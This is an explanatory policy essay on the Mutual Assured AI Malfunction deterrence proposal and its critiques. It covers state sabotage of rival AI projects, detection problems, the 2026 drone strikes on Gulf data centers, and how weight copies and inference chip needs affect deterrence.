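*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence that could exist without a treaty, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, if one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, so a state that expected this would have little reason to try.

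The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. MAIM relies on preventive sabotage of a rival's AI project rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to restrain Iran's nuclear program. They add that it can work even if the saboteur is never identified, because a state that expects to lose its project has reason to hold back.

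Rivals would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, and finally wider hostilities. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the main example of a project worth stopping is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs develop the next generation of AI without human researchers.

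None of these authors estimate how long sabotage would take to arrange. Spies who already had access to a rival's computers could perhaps act within days, but getting into a newly discovered secret site might take longer than the training run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that governments may be too slow to develop the methods they need. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that preparing such attacks is already the job of military cyber units, and that security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax". A secret state project would presumably have much better security than a company.

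Sabotage may also achieve too little. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training. If something goes wrong, they can go back to the last good saved version. If saboteurs set a run back ten days every month, a run with 85 days of training left would need about 128 days. That could give diplomats or military planners useful extra time, but the run would still finish.

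A cyberattack that destroyed hardware would do more damage, though it probably wouldn't destroy all of the hardware. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, likely affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. An operator who noticed an attack on AI chips could save many of them by turning off the power. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. A few games are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the technical argument that a cyberattack would leave some hardware intact.

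### Whether rivals would see it and agree when to act

A government can't sabotage a project it doesn't know about. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals could easily miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat. For example, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was about to pull ahead in AI.

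Chips and data centers are easier to watch than new training methods, which can matter just as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers credited better algorithms, among other things, for its low cost. Senior American officials said its release in January 2025 surprised them. Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that could end before a rival understands what is happening. Each side might then attack early because it fears the other is about to do the same.

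An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, also questions the common assumption that great powers can recognize the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

Even with good intelligence, governments might disagree about when a project had become dangerous enough to attack. AI takes over research gradually, so a state could automate a little more each month without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the proposal's argument circular, because rivals are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to carry out the threat.

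Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. By most projections, they write, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which leaves plenty of time to disrupt it. They also think deterrence can work without an exact limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments could start with vague warnings and add inspections later.

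Vague threats can work, but the argument about time is weaker. Several months may be enough to disrupt a project that a rival has already found. But if detection takes a year on average, a six-month recursion has a 61 percent chance of finishing unnoticed. Rivals probably watch the leading AI companies closely enough to detect a project there sooner, but a secret government project would be harder to detect.

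A treaty would help governments decide when to act more than it would help them detect covert runs. If they agreed that any run above 10²⁴ FLOP was a violation, they would still have to find the run, but they would not have to judge how close a model was to superintelligence.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MAIM also depends on AI projects having security strong enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival states to monitor the projects and interfere. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any such deterrence will be temporary because hardware and algorithms will keep improving.

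### The March 2026 drone strikes

A physical attack can be very quick once a government has decided on it. Most of the six months before Israel's 2007 strike on Syria's reactor were spent on the decision. On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. According to Amazon, drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

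Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery from the strikes, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reported that at the end of April the company still expected to need several months. In mid-September its Bahrain region was effectively offline, and Amazon said it couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, in an announcement quoted in Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026). An outage of more than six months would ruin most plans for a 145-day run, unless the state had spare chips elsewhere.

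Large data centers are hard to protect. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that an attacker can take a whole cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators. Reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. Six months after the strikes, the UAE was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja think the largest sites give off too much heat to be built underground easily.

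The strikes are much weaker evidence about whether anyone would attack a data center in the United States or China. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war with the country whose company owned the sites, so it didn't have to risk starting a war. Iran also wasn't trying to stop a training run. Its state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence operations.

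*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that appears harmless. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss the danger as science fiction. This doubt seems justified if the attack would come early and on suspicion alone. It is less convincing if leaders come to believe that a rival's model threatens their country's survival, but by then the model may already exist.

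### What an attack can no longer do once the run has ended

A finished model is a file that its owner can copy. A model with 2 trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 4 terabytes, which fits on one solid-state drive. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it to another site in under an hour. A secret site wouldn't have the slow connections that Plan A requires at licensed ones.

The state can also store copies during training. These files are several times larger than the finished model because they include the data needed to resume training, but they still fit on a few drives. If an attacker destroys the data center on day 100, the state loses its chips but can keep 100 days of work. It could finish in another 45 days with a second set of 100,000 H100s. With 10,000 it would need about 15 months, so an attack during the run can still cause a long delay.

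After day 145, destroying the data center no longer prevents the state from having the model, since a government hiding an important model would surely keep several copies. The strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf illustrate how copies limit losses. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes permanent losses for Amazon's customers in Bahrain and the UAE, but in the UAE zone that Amazon couldn't restore, customers lost only data that had no copy elsewhere.

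Bomb material is also easy to move, but nobody can duplicate it. Destroying half of a country's highly enriched uranium cuts the number of bombs it can make by about half, but a country that loses 99 of 100 copies of a model still has the model and can make more copies the same day. Unlike with uranium, no measurement can show that a government has given up its last copy of a model.

### Running the model still takes chips

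A state that has the weights also needs enough chips to run a large AI workforce. Producing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for every weight the model uses. If the model uses 200 billion of its weights for each token, a token takes about 4 × 10¹¹ operations, and an H100 working at 10 percent of its rated speed could produce about 250 tokens a second. If each AI agent needs 50 tokens a second, 100,000 H100s could run about 500,000 agents at once.

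An attacker who destroyed 90 percent of those chips would reduce the number of agents to about 50,000. That would be a serious loss for a state that wanted AI to do its research or run much of its economy. It would matter less if the main danger came from a few agents planning a cyberattack or helping to design a biological weapon. The model could be compressed to half a byte per weight, with some loss of quality, and would then take up 1 terabyte and fit in the memory of 16 H100s. That is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, and it could run about 80 agents.

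If the state needed to run many AI agents for a long time after training, other governments would have a second chance to respond. A nuclear program offers a similar chance between making the bomb material and finishing a weapon. Suppose a hidden site completes a 145-day training run and then uses its chips to run the model for two years. If the average detection time is four years, the chance that outsiders have found the site rises from 9 percent when training ends to 45 percent two years later. Cutting off the state's chip supply would also have more effect over that period, because the state couldn't replace chips that failed.

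Finding the model in a known data center would be harder. The chips would be doing the same kind of work as they do for an ordinary chatbot, so inspectors would have to establish which model was running and what it was working on. Scher and colleagues consider this much more difficult than checking whether anyone is training a new model.
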